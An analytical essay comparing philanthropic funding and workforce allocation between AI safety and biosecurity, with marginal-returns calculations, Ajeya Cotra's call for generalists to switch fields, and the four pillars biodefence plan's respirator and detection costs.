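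Berger adds that better AI models have made safety research more tractable. Researchers can now test for dangers that they could once only describe, and by early 2025 his technical team thought that progress depended mainly on money and people rather than on finding useful research directions. Part of the AI increase also corrects what Berger considers a mistake, since he thinks the funder spent too slowly on technical AI safety in 2024. He blames trouble hiring senior staff, disappointment with earlier grants, and a failure to notice how quickly AI progress was raising the value of the research.

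Coefficient Giving argues that some of the biggest risks to humanity may come from mirror bacteria or from viruses engineered with AI tools, and that defences need to improve quickly to keep pace. Most of its biosecurity plan concerns protective equipment, hardened buildings, detection and medicines. This argument is a reason to spend more on biosecurity than in 2024, but not a reason to choose $150 million over $50 million or $500 million.

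Coefficient Giving looks for problems that are important, neglected and tractable. These criteria help it decide which fields to enter, but they don't determine how much to spend there. Berger describes setting amounts by trying to equalise marginal returns, so that an extra dollar does roughly as much good in any of the funder's areas. This is the right test for a shift from AI safety to biosecurity, but Berger writes that the funder applies it within causes and only "sometimes across cause areas".

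He gives two reasons why the actual split may not follow the test closely. First, nearly every fund has a bigger budget in 2026, so he wants staff to spend less time on marginal trade-offs and more on ambitious projects, although some budget decisions are still zero-sum. Second, more of the money now comes from donors who want to support particular causes. Berger wrote in 2025 that the distribution of grants increasingly differs from what the leadership would recommend if it could choose freely.

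Coefficient Giving does not estimate in any of these documents what its last dollar spent on AI safety or on biosecurity achieves, or explain why it spends about five times as much on AI safety. Between 2024 and 2025, both budgets doubled and models got much better at virology tests, but the ratio barely changed. Coefficient Giving could have recalculated the split each year and reached a similar ratio, or it could have simply let both teams double their budgets.

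### Other funders lean further towards AI

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Its 2025 round is a useful comparison because AI and biosecurity groups competed directly. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that each of twelve evaluators estimated how much good each additional amount of money would do at each applicant. Tallinn then decided how much to defer to each evaluator, and could adjust the final amounts.

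The round recommended $34.33 million across all causes, a total that people sometimes mistake for the AI share. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside count based on the 89 recipients' websites, estimates the AI share at about $29.4 million and the biosecurity share at about $2.6 million. The ratio is roughly 11 to 1, about twice Coefficient Giving's. The lowest biosecurity estimate, $2.25 million, equals the fund's recommendations for two recipients: $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and $754,000 for SecureBio.

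The evaluators worked in three panels, which disagreed sharply about SecureDNA and SecureBio. The six evaluators on the main panel recommended about 15% of their money for the two groups, while the freedom panel recommended about 0.5% and the fairness panel recommended nothing. A different mix of evaluators could have doubled biosecurity's share or reduced it to nothing, so the final ratio of 11 to 1 is weak evidence of what experts in general think. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* also lists special rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, but none for biosecurity.

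Smaller projects may find it harder to get biosecurity money than they used to. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, is closing. Its successor, announced in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, will for now support biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI. The new fund's staff say that they see fewer opportunities in the rest of biosecurity and know less about it, though their lack of expertise isn't evidence about the field. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $50 million in 2025 across AI, nuclear weapons and other risks, but it gives no figure for biosecurity.

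### Does five to one mean too little for biosecurity?

In the logarithmic model, with equal tractability, a 5.4 to 1 split between AI safety and biosecurity is right if AI is 5.4 times as dangerous as biology. Ord and the tournament's experts put the multiple at about 3, in which case the next dollar would do about 1.8 times as much good in biosecurity as in AI safety. The superforecasters' multiple for extinction is 38, in which case the next dollar would do seven times as much good in AI safety.

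If Coefficient Giving had moved a tenth of its 2025 AI money, about $35 million, to biosecurity, its AI safety budget would have fallen from $351 million to $316 million and its biosecurity budget would have risen from $65 million to $100 million. In the model, the gain is proportional to ln(100/65), or 0.43, and the loss to ln(351/316), or 0.105, so the transfer does net good if AI risk is less than about 4.1 times biological risk. Four of the five ratios from Ord and the tournament are below 4.1, one of them only just, and the superforecasters' ratio of 38 is far above it.

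But that calculation leaves out other funders' spending. Suppose governments spend $100 million a year on biodefence that is as useful against the worst pandemics as Coefficient Giving's grants, and other donors spend $100 million a year on AI safety. The transfer is then worthwhile only if AI risk is less than about 2.4 times biological risk, and all five comparisons favour leaving the money in AI safety.

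Both of those sums are invented. The one for AI donors is at least the right order of magnitude, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview together directed more than $80 million in 2025, though not all of it to AI. It leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. The government figure is much harder to guess. Governments spend far more than any philanthropist on vaccines, public health laboratories and outbreak monitoring, but much of that money goes to familiar diseases and would do little against an engineered virus or a mirror bacterium. To judge whether biosecurity is neglected, we need to know how much of the government money would help in the worst cases, which would be more informative than another comparison of private budgets.

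Coefficient Giving also wants to fund people who will press governments to stockpile reusable respirators and keep paying for pathogen-agnostic detection. If a $1 million campaign has a one in ten chance of securing $100 million of useful public spending, it brings in $10 million on average. AI safety offers similar opportunities, but its public institutions are newer. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

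Rejected proposals would be better evidence than any ratio between the two budgets. If Coefficient Giving turned down biosecurity projects that were better than the weakest AI projects it funded, it should have moved money from AI to biosecurity, regardless of how much it spent on each. It expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, but it hasn't published enough about them for an outsider to compare the two fields.

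### Too few people to give the money away

Staff at Coefficient Giving expect a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The funder's biosecurity budget for 2025 falls within that range. The grantmaking estimates come from a job advertisement, so they are probably high, but they are some evidence that hiring one good grantmaker could matter as much as changing the split between AI and biosecurity. The funder often hires fewer people than it planned to, and in May it extended its deadline because too few people had applied.

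Some people doubt the shortage is so severe. A commenter who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five AI organisations he thought could each use another $10 million. He pointed out that the fund takes on temporary evaluators who allocate millions of dollars in a month or two, and asked why, if this works, Coefficient Giving can't do the same.

A member of Coefficient Giving's staff replied that a good organisation may still lack money because it wants a wider range of donors, because nobody has had time to review its latest plans, or because the extra spending would do some good but not enough to meet the funder's standard. The staff member added that the new grantmakers would spend most of their time identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes much longer than judging applications. The reply is convincing about new organisations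 but less so about existing ones. If good groups are waiting for a review, a quick, slightly careless one may be better than none.

The funder has since sped up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides its main investigator, and a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an AI safety institute took 12 days from the first conversation. But the funder is still short of grantmakers. If AI money is unspent because nobody has time to give it away, sending some of it to biosecurity would barely reduce AI safety grants this year, though it would reduce them later, when there are enough grantmakers to use the money.

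Biosecurity is also short of people, but some biodefence consists of buying things. A fairly small staff can spend a large sum on respirators, whereas a research group has to grow one hire at a time. AI safety groups can similarly spend money on computing power, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for it, but it is useful only to researchers who already have good experiments to run. If people stay scarcer than money, the best case for moving money from AI safety to biosecurity is for purchases that need few people.

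### Donations from Anthropic's staff and shareholders

The amount of money could soon change much more than the split between AI and biosecurity. Ransohoff (2026) reports in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that the company matches its employees' donations on very generous terms. Most of this wealth is in Anthropic shares, which are hard to sell until the company lists on a stock exchange. In September 2026, Smith reported that Anthropic planned to list later that year.

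According to TNW, Ransohoff estimates the charitable assets of Anthropic's founders, its employees and the OpenAI Foundation at roughly $370 billion. The foundation's stake in OpenAI accounts for about $220 billion, which leaves around $150 billion from Anthropic's founders and employees. If they give away 10% a year, as she assumes donors will, they would give about $15 billion a year, more than seven times what Coefficient Giving expects to give to all causes in 2026.

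The 10% is the weakest part of the estimate. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that in earlier booms the wealthy gave about 1% to 1.5% a year, despite very public efforts to make them give more. At those rates, $150 billion would produce between $1.5 billion and $2.3 billion a year, though the same contributor thinks the total could also turn out to be a radical underestimate. Many donors will probably put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that give an immediate tax deduction but let the donor choose a charity later. Fortune (2026) warns that some of this money may never reach a charity. It also reports that these funds pay out around a quarter of their assets each year, well above Ransohoff's 10%, though that average could include many accounts that pay out nothing.

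Nobody knows how much of this would go to biosecurity. When Smith asked how large Coefficient Giving might become, Berger said he had "basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own choices. TNW notes that Coefficient Giving is the largest expected beneficiary, so it has an interest in high estimates. If donors gave the low estimate of $1.5 billion a year and a tenth went to biosecurity, that tenth would match everything Coefficient Giving had reported committing to the field in 2026.

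Ransohoff expects much of the early money to go towards making the transition to advanced AI go well. If she is right, AI safety will become less neglected, and a funder that wants to equalise marginal returns should shift towards biosecurity before the money arrives. Coefficient Giving has two good reasons not to shift too far. First, groups that test Anthropic's models need some donors who don't own Anthropic shares. Second, a new AI safety organisation is worth more if other donors will later pay to expand it, so the new money can make earlier AI safety grants more valuable, even though it makes later ones less valuable.

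## Ajeya Cotra's 2025 call for generalists to move to biosecurity

New donors could double biosecurity's budget in a year, but the field would still need people to run the projects, and some suitable people already work in AI safety. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra (2025), who then worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, suggested that a number of generalists in effective altruism should probably switch from AI safety and policy to biosecurity.

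Cotra put the existential risk from AI at about 20 to 30% and from biology at about 1 to 3%, and called AI risk "a lot more important overall". But she thought biosecurity was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work that could remove a large part of the problem. She found such work much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical safety.

Cotra was addressing people who are good at operations, analysis, writing or generally getting things done, and who chose AI because it seemed the most important problem. Her argument gives good alignment researchers no reason to leave. She thought moving to biosecurity would appeal most to people who can't tell whether their AI work does any good, and to people trained in engineering or the hard sciences. It might also suit someone who prefers technical problems with clear feedback to communications and politics, but who wouldn't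 make a good machine-learning researcher. She wrote that a background in biology matters less than many assume. She suggested starting with Andrew Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity team, which was setting up organisations to detect pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and develop sterilisation technology.

Cotra acknowledged that little work lay behind the post. She wrote that biosecurity is "definitely not my lane" and that she was partly deferring to others on the size of the biological risk. She later named Snyder-Beattie as her main source, so their matching estimates of 1 to 3% are not independent. She was also recruiting for a colleague's team, but people who work on AI rarely advise others to leave the field, and she had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

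Julian Hazell, in *julianhazell's quick takes*, endorsed her suggestion, though he hadn't thought about it much either. He was confident only that generalists looking for their next job should strongly consider biosecurity. This claim is easier to accept than Cotra's version because someone between jobs doesn't leave a project unfinished.

### The break-even sum

In the logarithmic model, where the next dollar does good in proportion to risk times tractability divided by spending (*R* × *k* / *S*), it does more good in biosecurity if

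*k*(bio) / *k*(AI) > [*R*(AI) / *R*(bio)] ÷ [*S*(AI) / *S*(bio)]

Cotra puts the risk from AI at 20–30% and the risk from biology at 1–3%, which makes AI 6.7 to 30 times as dangerous. Coefficient Giving spent 5.4 times as much on AI safety as on biosecurity in 2025. We can divide the risk ratio by the spending ratio to estimate how tractable biosecurity must be to merit the next dollar. On these figures, it must be 1.2 to 5.6 times as tractable as AI safety, or 2.3 times at the midpoints of her ranges (25% and 2%).

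Several assumptions go into that result, and changing them one at a time moves it a long way.

| Assumption | How many times as tractable biosecurity must be |
|---|---|
| Cotra's ranges, with spending at 5.4 to 1 | 1.2 to 5.6 |
| Doubling a budget cuts the next dollar's value by 29%, not by half | 2.9 to 12.9 |
| Doubling a budget cuts the next dollar's value by 65%, not by half | 0.5 to 2.4 |
| Other funders add $100 million to each field | 2.4 to 11 |
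| Humanity has to survive both risks | 1.5 to 7.9 |
| Biological existential risk is only 0.1% | 37 to 56 |
| The aim is to prevent the death of a tenth of humanity | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The second and third rows replace the logarithm with curves on which returns diminish more slowly or more quickly. Nobody has measured which curve is right for either field. The fourth row uses two invented amounts from the budget comparison above, $100 million of government biodefence spending and $100 million from other AI donors. Together they reduce the spending ratio to 2.7 to 1.

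The fifth row corrects an oversight in the simple sum. If AI has a 25% chance of destroying humanity's prospects, then a quarter of the worlds that biosecurity saves are lost anyway. Preventing a biological catastrophe is therefore worth about a quarter less than it first appears, while preventing an AI catastrophe loses only the 1 to 3% that biology might take. (This treats the two risks as independent.)

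The row for 0.1% applies if David Thorstad is right that there is very little evidence for existential biorisk. In that case, no plausible difference in tractability could justify moving to biosecurity to reduce existential risk. The last row uses the forecasting tournament's estimates that AI is 2.7 to 4 times as likely as engineered pathogens to kill a tenth of humanity. On that measure, the next dollar does more good in biosecurity even if biosecurity is somewhat less tractable.

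Budgets have also grown since Cotra wrote. Estimates of the 2026 spending ratio range from about 4.4 to 6.7, which puts the requirement between 1.0 and 6.8.

### Is biosecurity that much more tractable?

Cotra gave no number for tractability. Snyder-Beattie and Alley made one of the few attempts at a figure in *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*. They think most of the projects on their list could each reduce catastrophic biological risk by more than about 1% of its current level.

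A biosecurity project that cuts a 1 to 3% existential risk by one part in a hundred removes 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points of risk. To match that, an AI project would need to remove about one part in 3,000 of AI risk on the assumptions least favourable to biosecurity, or about one part in 670 on the most favourable. Both fractions are small, but most generalists in AI safety would struggle to show whether a policy brief or a conference achieves even one part in 3,000.

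The 1% is a rough guess. Snyder-Beattie and Alley say they have not investigated the details of each idea thoroughly, and their confidence varies widely from idea to idea. A project's cost also matters, since a 1% reduction for $5 million is much better value than the same reduction for $500 million.

Cotra's remark about people who can't tell whether their AI work is net positive may support her case better than any estimate of this kind. Suppose a policy campaign has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm. Its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to help, and this fivefold difference alone nearly matches the 5.6 at the top of her range. Some AI policy work is probably this uncertain, because a rule that slows careful developers may help careless ones, whereas stockpiling respirators seems less likely to backfire.

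Technical AI safety is different because its experiments mostly need people who can do machine learning. Alexander Berger's view that better models have made safety research more tractable is about these experiments. If he is right, AI safety as a whole may be no harder to improve than biosecurity, even though the part open to generalists is still harder. The calculation above can't capture this because it doesn't separate the work generalists can do from the rest of each field.

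### Eli Lifland's objections

In the comments on Cotra's post, Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress, questioned the comparison. He asked whether the 1 to 3% included biological catastrophes that AI helps to cause, and whether it allowed for superintelligent AI arriving soon.

Cotra replied that she was largely deferring to Snyder-Beattie. She guessed that his figure includes people who use AI to design worse pathogens and release them deliberately or accidentally, but excludes a misaligned AI that uses pathogens to take power. Since biodefence would also help against such an AI, she thought her comparison somewhat favoured AI. She added that Snyder-Beattie expects superintelligence about as soon as she does and that his figure takes this into account. Discounting the 1 to 3% because AGI may come soon would therefore count short timelines twice, while a reader who expects AGI in 2050 might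 raise the figure.

Lifland's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that comparing only the chances of existential catastrophe leaves out much of what makes AI important. People who shape AI might also make a good future much better, prevent vast suffering, or stop a small group from using AI to seize power. He generally favours working on whatever will determine the future once somebody builds it, particularly if that may happen soon.

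Cotra accepted that people who care about these things and are well suited to work on them have a much stronger reason than most to stay in AI. But she said that the vast majority of generalists in effective altruism who work on AI are trying to prevent an AI takeover or ordinary misuse, and that this work can be compared fairly directly with preventing a pandemic.

Her reply is persuasive about individuals. A person who organises workshops on chatbot misuse gets no credit for the value of a well-designed future, because the workshops don't affect it. But the reply depends on a claim about people's current work, for which she gave no data, and that work can change. If half of AI's importance lies outside survival and a generalist could easily move to work on that half, AI risk should count double in the sum, and biosecurity would need to be 2.5 to 11 times as tractable. The generalist could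 also stay in AI safety and change projects.

### About 1,100 people against 160

Cotra was recruiting people rather than raising money, so the ratio of workers is more relevant than the ratio of budgets. A member of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team estimated that about 160 people work full-time on reducing existential risk from biology, according to *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* (Ayushmaan Sharma, 2026). The estimate excludes people for whom biosecurity is only part of the job and people whose work helps only indirectly. Perhaps fewer than 30 of the 160 specialise in biodefence.

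About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. This total is the sum of staff numbers at 115 organisations, estimated largely from their websites. A few of the organisations have since closed. A researcher at one listed group said that it had about 18 technical staff, not ten, and that many people do safety work at organisations that don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations. An academic at another group said that only about a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on the most serious AI risks. Undercounting is probably the larger error, so 1,100 is more likely to be too low than too high.

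These counts give a ratio of about 7 to 1. With Cotra's ranges, the next worker would do more good in biosecurity only if it is more than 1.0 to 4.4 times as tractable as AI safety, a slightly lower threshold than for the next dollar. The ratio for 2026 may be higher, because the AI count is older and the number of technical safety researchers has grown by about a fifth each year. But the biosecurity count is much stricter, and including people in government and public health who do some relevant work would lower the ratio, perhaps by a lot.

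The same model gives a rough estimate of how many people should move from AI safety to biosecurity before the next worker would do equal good in either field. Suppose the risk is 25% for AI and 2% for biosecurity, and the fields start with 1,100 and 160 workers respectively. Nobody should move if biosecurity is 1.8 times as tractable as AI safety or less. About 14 people should move if it is twice as tractable, about 84 if it is three times as tractable, and about 200 if it is five times as tractable.

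So "a number of generalists" could mean a dozen people or a couple of hundred. Since alignment researchers should mostly stay, nearly all the movers would come from the 500 non-technical workers. Moving 84 people would take about one in six of those workers, a large loss for AI policy and advocacy, and would increase the biosecurity workforce by half. These numbers also rest on the false assumption that all workers are interchangeable.

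### An engineer and a machine-learning researcher

Suppose an engineer and a machine-learning researcher both work in AI safety. The engineer runs events and edits reports, producing one unit of useful work a year. In biosecurity she would design and test respirators and produce five. The researcher produces six units a year in AI safety. He is unusually able, so he would also produce six in biosecurity. Because AI is the larger problem, let a unit of AI safety work be worth 3 points and a unit of biosecurity work be worth 1.

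| Worker | Value per year in AI safety | Value per year in biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1 × 3 = 3 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Machine-learning researcher | 6 × 3 = 18 | 6 × 1 = 6 |

If both stay in AI safety, they do 21 points of good a year. If the engineer moves to biosecurity, the total rises to 23. If the researcher moves instead, it falls to 9, even though he would be better at biosecurity than she would. The engineer produces a sixth as much as the researcher in AI safety but five-sixths as much in biosecurity, so her comparative advantage is in biosecurity. She should therefore move even if AI is the larger problem and the researcher is better at both kinds of work.

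A comparative advantage in biosecurity doesn't always justify moving, though. If a unit of AI safety work were worth 6 points, the engineer would do 6 points of good by staying and only 5 by moving. She might also produce far more than one unit in AI safety if her job there used her training, such as building secure hardware. The example depends on her current job making poor use of her skills, which is much of what Cotra had in mind when she singled out people with a background in mechanical engineering or materials science. A generalist who has only ever written and managed gains less from moving, because those skills produce similar amounts of work in either field.

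The loss to AI safety also depends on who takes the engineer's old job. If her employer can hire somebody from outside the field who does 80% as much, the field loses 0.6 points a year, instead of the 3 it would lose if the job stayed empty. Some jobs might well stay empty. In its May 2026 hiring round, Coefficient Giving (2026) wanted at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists for its AI and biosecurity teams, and described itself as "acutely capacity-constrained". A good grantmaker on the AI side is also a generalist, but probably shouldn't leave to run a respirator warehouse.

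### Retraining and short timelines

A worker who changes fields produces little while learning the new one. Suppose she does *a* points of good a year if she stays and *b* if she moves, and that retraining takes *r* years in which she does none. Moving is better only if the time that remains before AGI, *T*, satisfies

*T* > *r* × *b* / (*b* − *a*)

The engineer gains 5 points a year by moving and gives up 3, so *T* must be more than 2.5 times as long as the retraining. A year of retraining is worthwhile if AGI is more than two and a half years away. A two-year degree, the kind of route Claire Zabel suggested in 2017, is worthwhile if AGI is more than five years away.

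There are now much faster routes. Pivotal (2026), which runs research fellowships, advertised nine funded weeks of biodefence work in London between August and October, with one-to-one mentoring and no biology experience required. The engineer would make up for nine weeks of retraining in about five months. Strong projects could get up to two more months of funding, and using all of it would raise that to about ten months. Coefficient Giving also pays for people to move into careers that reduce AI or biological risk, and aims to decide on applications within six weeks. So money for retraining is available, at least to applicants funders find promising.

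The result depends heavily on how much more good the worker does by moving. If the engineer did 4.5 points of good a year in AI safety instead of 3, the same nine weeks would take about 21 months to make up. Someone who expects AGI within two years should therefore move only if they expect to do clearly more good in biosecurity.

The formula also assumes that a trained worker does good at a steady rate. But short timelines reduce the value of slow projects more than the formula implies, whether the project is stockpiling masks or campaigning for a new AI law.

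Newcomers also take up other people's time. Sharma, who has launched several mentored research programmes, says the availability of mentors is the biggest constraint on any of them. A shortage of mentors could seriously limit a field of 160 people if several dozen newcomers arrived at once, though Sharma thinks even 20 to 30 minutes a week with a mentor can decide whether someone changes career.

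### A plan and money, but few founders

Tyler John, another writer in effective altruism, makes a similar case but is more alarmed about the near future. He thinks AI is close to giving many people the knowledge to cause a biological catastrophe, that companies' safeguards are easy to get around, and that openly available models will stay only a few months behind the best ones. He concludes that controlling access will probably fail and that biodefence is the approach most likely to work.

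John thinks a lack of knowledge, rather than a lack of practical skill, stops most would-be attackers. The laboratory trial with novices is evidence against the strong form of that view, since most people who had the right materials still failed. But his claim about careers doesn't depend on this. He has heard that biosecurity has a plan and money but lacks entrepreneurial people who can run a large project on their own. He wants the next three to five such people who are undecided between biosecurity and AI to choose biosecurity. They don't need a background in biology. He thinks AI safety has more need of specialised skills such as machine learning, communications and diplomacy.

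Cotra and John are asking for different people, which affects how many should move. John wants a handful of founders, while Cotra's generalists include many who would be excellent employees but wouldn't start anything. If biosecurity mainly lacks founders, a good operations manager who leaves an AI policy group may find few organisations ready to hire her. She could be very valuable once a founder has started a project and raised money. This is a reason for founders to move first, and for other generalists to move when offered a specific job.

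Sharma takes a broader view, saying biosecurity is ready for people of any background who work quickly and have a record of finishing things. He considers experience in supply chains, logistics, government and national security especially useful. He wrote in a personal capacity, but he works on student groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism and does a lot of recruiting, which may incline him to think the field can absorb more people. Still, he, John and Coefficient Giving's biosecurity staff all describe a shortage of people who can run a project without supervision.

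### Why people stay in AI

John gives reasons to doubt that people have already sorted themselves into the jobs where they do most good, so having 1,100 people in AI safety and 160 in biosecurity may not be evidence that the split is about right. AI is new, fast-moving and interesting, and work on it has higher status, pays a good deal more and gives people experience that helps with later jobs. He admits that such things have influenced his own choices more than the strength of the case for existential risk has.

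A commenter on John's post offered a less cynical explanation, arguing that there are few good routes into work on the worst biological risks and that the case for human extinction from biology is less convincing than the case for extinction from AI. John agreed with much of this, but he gives the second point less weight because he doubts that most people in the community care only about extinction. He concluded that poor recruitment and publicity are probably the largest cause.

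Part of that failure comes from information hazards, which are facts or ideas that could cause harm if they spread. Biosecurity specialists avoid describing in public how a pathogen might threaten everyone, because doing so might help somebody make one, so newcomers often can't read the arguments that persuaded people already in the field. One organiser of a local effective altruism group reported that members, including biologists and engineers who would be good at biosecurity, often dismiss it for this reason. The organiser saw three options: ask members to trust the experts, find a public case that reveals nothing dangerous, or accept that too few people will choose the field.

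In biosecurity, even experienced people disagree about what is safe to share, so junior people defer to senior ones and settle on a few approved topics. One biosecurity researcher complained of hearing "are you going to do PPE or UVC?" (protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light) too often. Entrepreneurial people, whom the field most needs, are perhaps the least likely to enjoy working like this. AI safety has had no comparable problem. Its researchers argue in public about how a system might deceive its developers, so a student can follow the debate, find a mistake and get noticed.

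Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether generalists should move to biosecurity. The break-even calculation depends heavily on Snyder-Beattie's estimate of a 1 to 3% risk, and outsiders who can't see his reasons for it have to trust him or ignore him. People can openly discuss the threat from mirror bacteria, which Snyder-Beattie raised in his answer to Thorstad under Cotra's post. Discussing it openly probably helps recruitment more than another private assurance would.

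Some specialists now think the caution went too far. The Coefficient Giving staff member who counted the 160 workers wrote in 2026 that he and others had given too little weight to the downsides of secrecy. He argued that secrecy does more harm when little time remains, and achieves less if open AI models may reveal the dangerous information anyway. He still discourages people from trying to invent new ways to kill everyone. Max Görlitz, who works on biosecurity policy and research, replied to Sharma that too much of what the field knows is in private documents and chats, including dozens of his own unpublished drafts.

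### Have people switched?

Some people have moved into biosecurity since October 2025, but the evidence is anecdotal. Sharma wrote in July 2026 that many of his collaborators and friends had started working directly on biological risk or recruiting and training people for the wider field. He does not say how many or whether they came from AI safety. Cotra may not have influenced any of them, since funding and public attention were growing at the same time.

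New programmes are easier to verify. Besides Pivotal's fellowship, Sharma lists several fellowships on AI and biology, as well as a relaunched biosecurity course and a fellowship for entrepreneurs at the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Pivotal wanted at least 20 fellows in its first group, equal to an eighth of the field's full-time workers. If half of them stayed, that one programme would have increased the biosecurity workforce by about 6%. But a fellowship shows only that somebody is willing to train people, not that those people have left AI safety or will remain in biosecurity.

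A before-and-after count would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have made one. The estimate of 160 can't show a change because there is no earlier figure made in the same way. Nine months after Cotra's post, Sharma still described a shortage of people as the field's main constraint, so any wave of generalists leaving AI safety was too small to end it.

Alejo Acelas gave the most detailed individual account in a reply to Sharma's post. He had just finished a year-long biosecurity project, though he had never planned to work in the field. The project began with a very basic demonstration of a product for checking who orders synthetic DNA. Reports on biosecurity priorities often stress such checks, but he found that at most a handful of people had made them their own priority, and many of those had other demanding work. Senior people readily gave him advice because they were so pleased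 that somebody was working on it. His experience supports Cotra's claim that a newcomer can quickly find important work that others have neglected. He also saw many other people join during the year. But he may not stay, because he now thinks that helping non-technical effective altruist organisations use AI is even more neglected.

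## The four pillars programme and what more money and people would buy

Cotra sent interested generalists to Snyder-Beattie's team, which published its main plan the same month. *The four pillars* proposes protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out ("biohardening"), early detection, and medicines that scientists develop after identifying the pathogen. The first three should keep people alive and essential services running until the medicines arrive. Snyder-Beattie thinks they could give widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

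| Pillar | Target for the end of 2027 | Estimated cost | People working on it in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Respirators for 30 million critical US workers, available within 24 hours | Under $500 million | About 3 |
| Biohardening | A tested guide that lets ordinary people protect a building within two weeks | $5–10 million a year | None full-time on vapours or improvised filters |
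| Detection | Recognise any new pathogen at least a month before it infects most people | Under about $100 million a year | 10 to 12 |
| Medicines | None | No estimate | One researcher on Snyder-Beattie's team |

The staff numbers come from an interview Snyder-Beattie gave to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. They leave out the many scientists who work on vaccines and disease surveillance for other reasons. The costs are his team's own estimates. They are at least consistent with the total, since the respirators plus two years of the next two pillars come to about $720 million.

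### Why the plan relies on masks and filters

The usual way to prepare for a pandemic is to list the most worrying pathogens and develop a vaccine or drug for each. This works reasonably well against natural diseases, but an attacker can choose a pathogen that isn't on the list or alter one that is. Soviet weapons scientists spent years trying to make pathogens that medicines couldn't stop. Until recently, any such list would probably have omitted mirror bacteria.

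Every pathogen that harms people has to get into their bodies, and there are only a few ways in. Snyder-Beattie's *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* argues that breathing is the hardest route to block. People can treat water, cook food and cover their skin, but they can't stop breathing for long. Rich countries have largely got rid of waterborne epidemics but still have respiratory ones.

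Physical defences can also be in place before an attack. Governments hope to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new virus, but Snyder-Beattie points out that the Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected roughly 80% of China's population in six weeks.

Masks don't protect crops, so the plan would be a poor one if attacks on agriculture were the main danger. Snyder-Beattie attributes less than 5% of the risk to such attacks and less than 1% to attacks that make the planet uninhabitable. His colleague Adin Richards studied an extreme case in which every crop dies at once and none ever grows again, and concluded that the United States could still feed its people with bacteria grown on natural gas. These percentages are one team's judgement, but the reasoning is public for others to check.

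Until recently, Snyder-Beattie thought protecting whole societies this way would have to wait until AGI made industry far more productive, because he imagined people would need something like spacesuits and airlocks. After more calculations, he now thinks existing respirators and good air filters could protect a household even from mirror bacteria. His remaining doubt is whether enough households could get them.

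### Esvelt's "Delay, Detect, Defend"

Kevin Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) had already proposed a similar strategy. Esvelt is a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of SecureBio and SecureDNA, so he has a stake in some of what he recommends. He expected that within a decade tens of thousands of people would be able to start a pandemic, and he wanted governments to delay this while they built defences.

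His "delay" measures are a treaty against experiments that identify pandemic-capable viruses, compulsory insurance against catastrophic research accidents, and screening of all synthetic DNA orders. He estimates that universal screening could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. He also claims that these policies would cost governments nothing and barely affect science. That seems optimistic, because somebody has to enforce the policies, and scientists whose experiments were banned would probably disagree that the effect on science was small.

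The four pillars focus on what to do once prevention has failed, but they don't replace it. Snyder-Beattie calls prevention "Plan A" and said in August 2025 that most of his budget went to it. Delay and defence also help each other. If screening keeps dangerous capabilities out of reach for three more years, a respirator programme that runs two years late may still be ready in time.

Snyder-Beattie and Esvelt disagree more about equipment. Snyder-Beattie wants very cheap masks now. Esvelt wants a comfortable respirator that leaves most of the face visible and uses a battery-powered fan to blow filtered air to the wearer, but nobody had developed a cheap enough version when he wrote. He also treats far-UVC light as central, while Snyder-Beattie sees it as a longer-term project.

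### What a respirator costs

The mask in Snyder-Beattie's plan is an elastomeric respirator, a reusable mask of rubber or silicone with replaceable filters. He is reasonably confident that the price can fall to $10, partly through cheaper silicone and a design with one filter instead of two. Tests suggest the mask would last 20 years in storage, so at $10 it would cost 50 cents per person per year.

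Both numbers are uncertain. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, paid about $50 for his own mask, and *The four pillars* says only that such masks can last more than ten years. A $50 mask that lasts ten years costs $5 per person per year, ten times the earlier figure. But some overseas manufacturers already claim to make them for less than $5 each.

| Who gets a mask | At $5 each | At $10 each | At $50 each |
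|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million critical workers | $150 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| 50 million essential workers | $250 million | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
| All 340 million Americans | $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $17 billion |

The number of workers a country must protect is also uncertain. *The four pillars* cites studies with estimates ranging from 12 to 45 million for the United States. Esvelt counts about 10% of the population, or 34 million people, in food, water, energy, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* uses 50 million.

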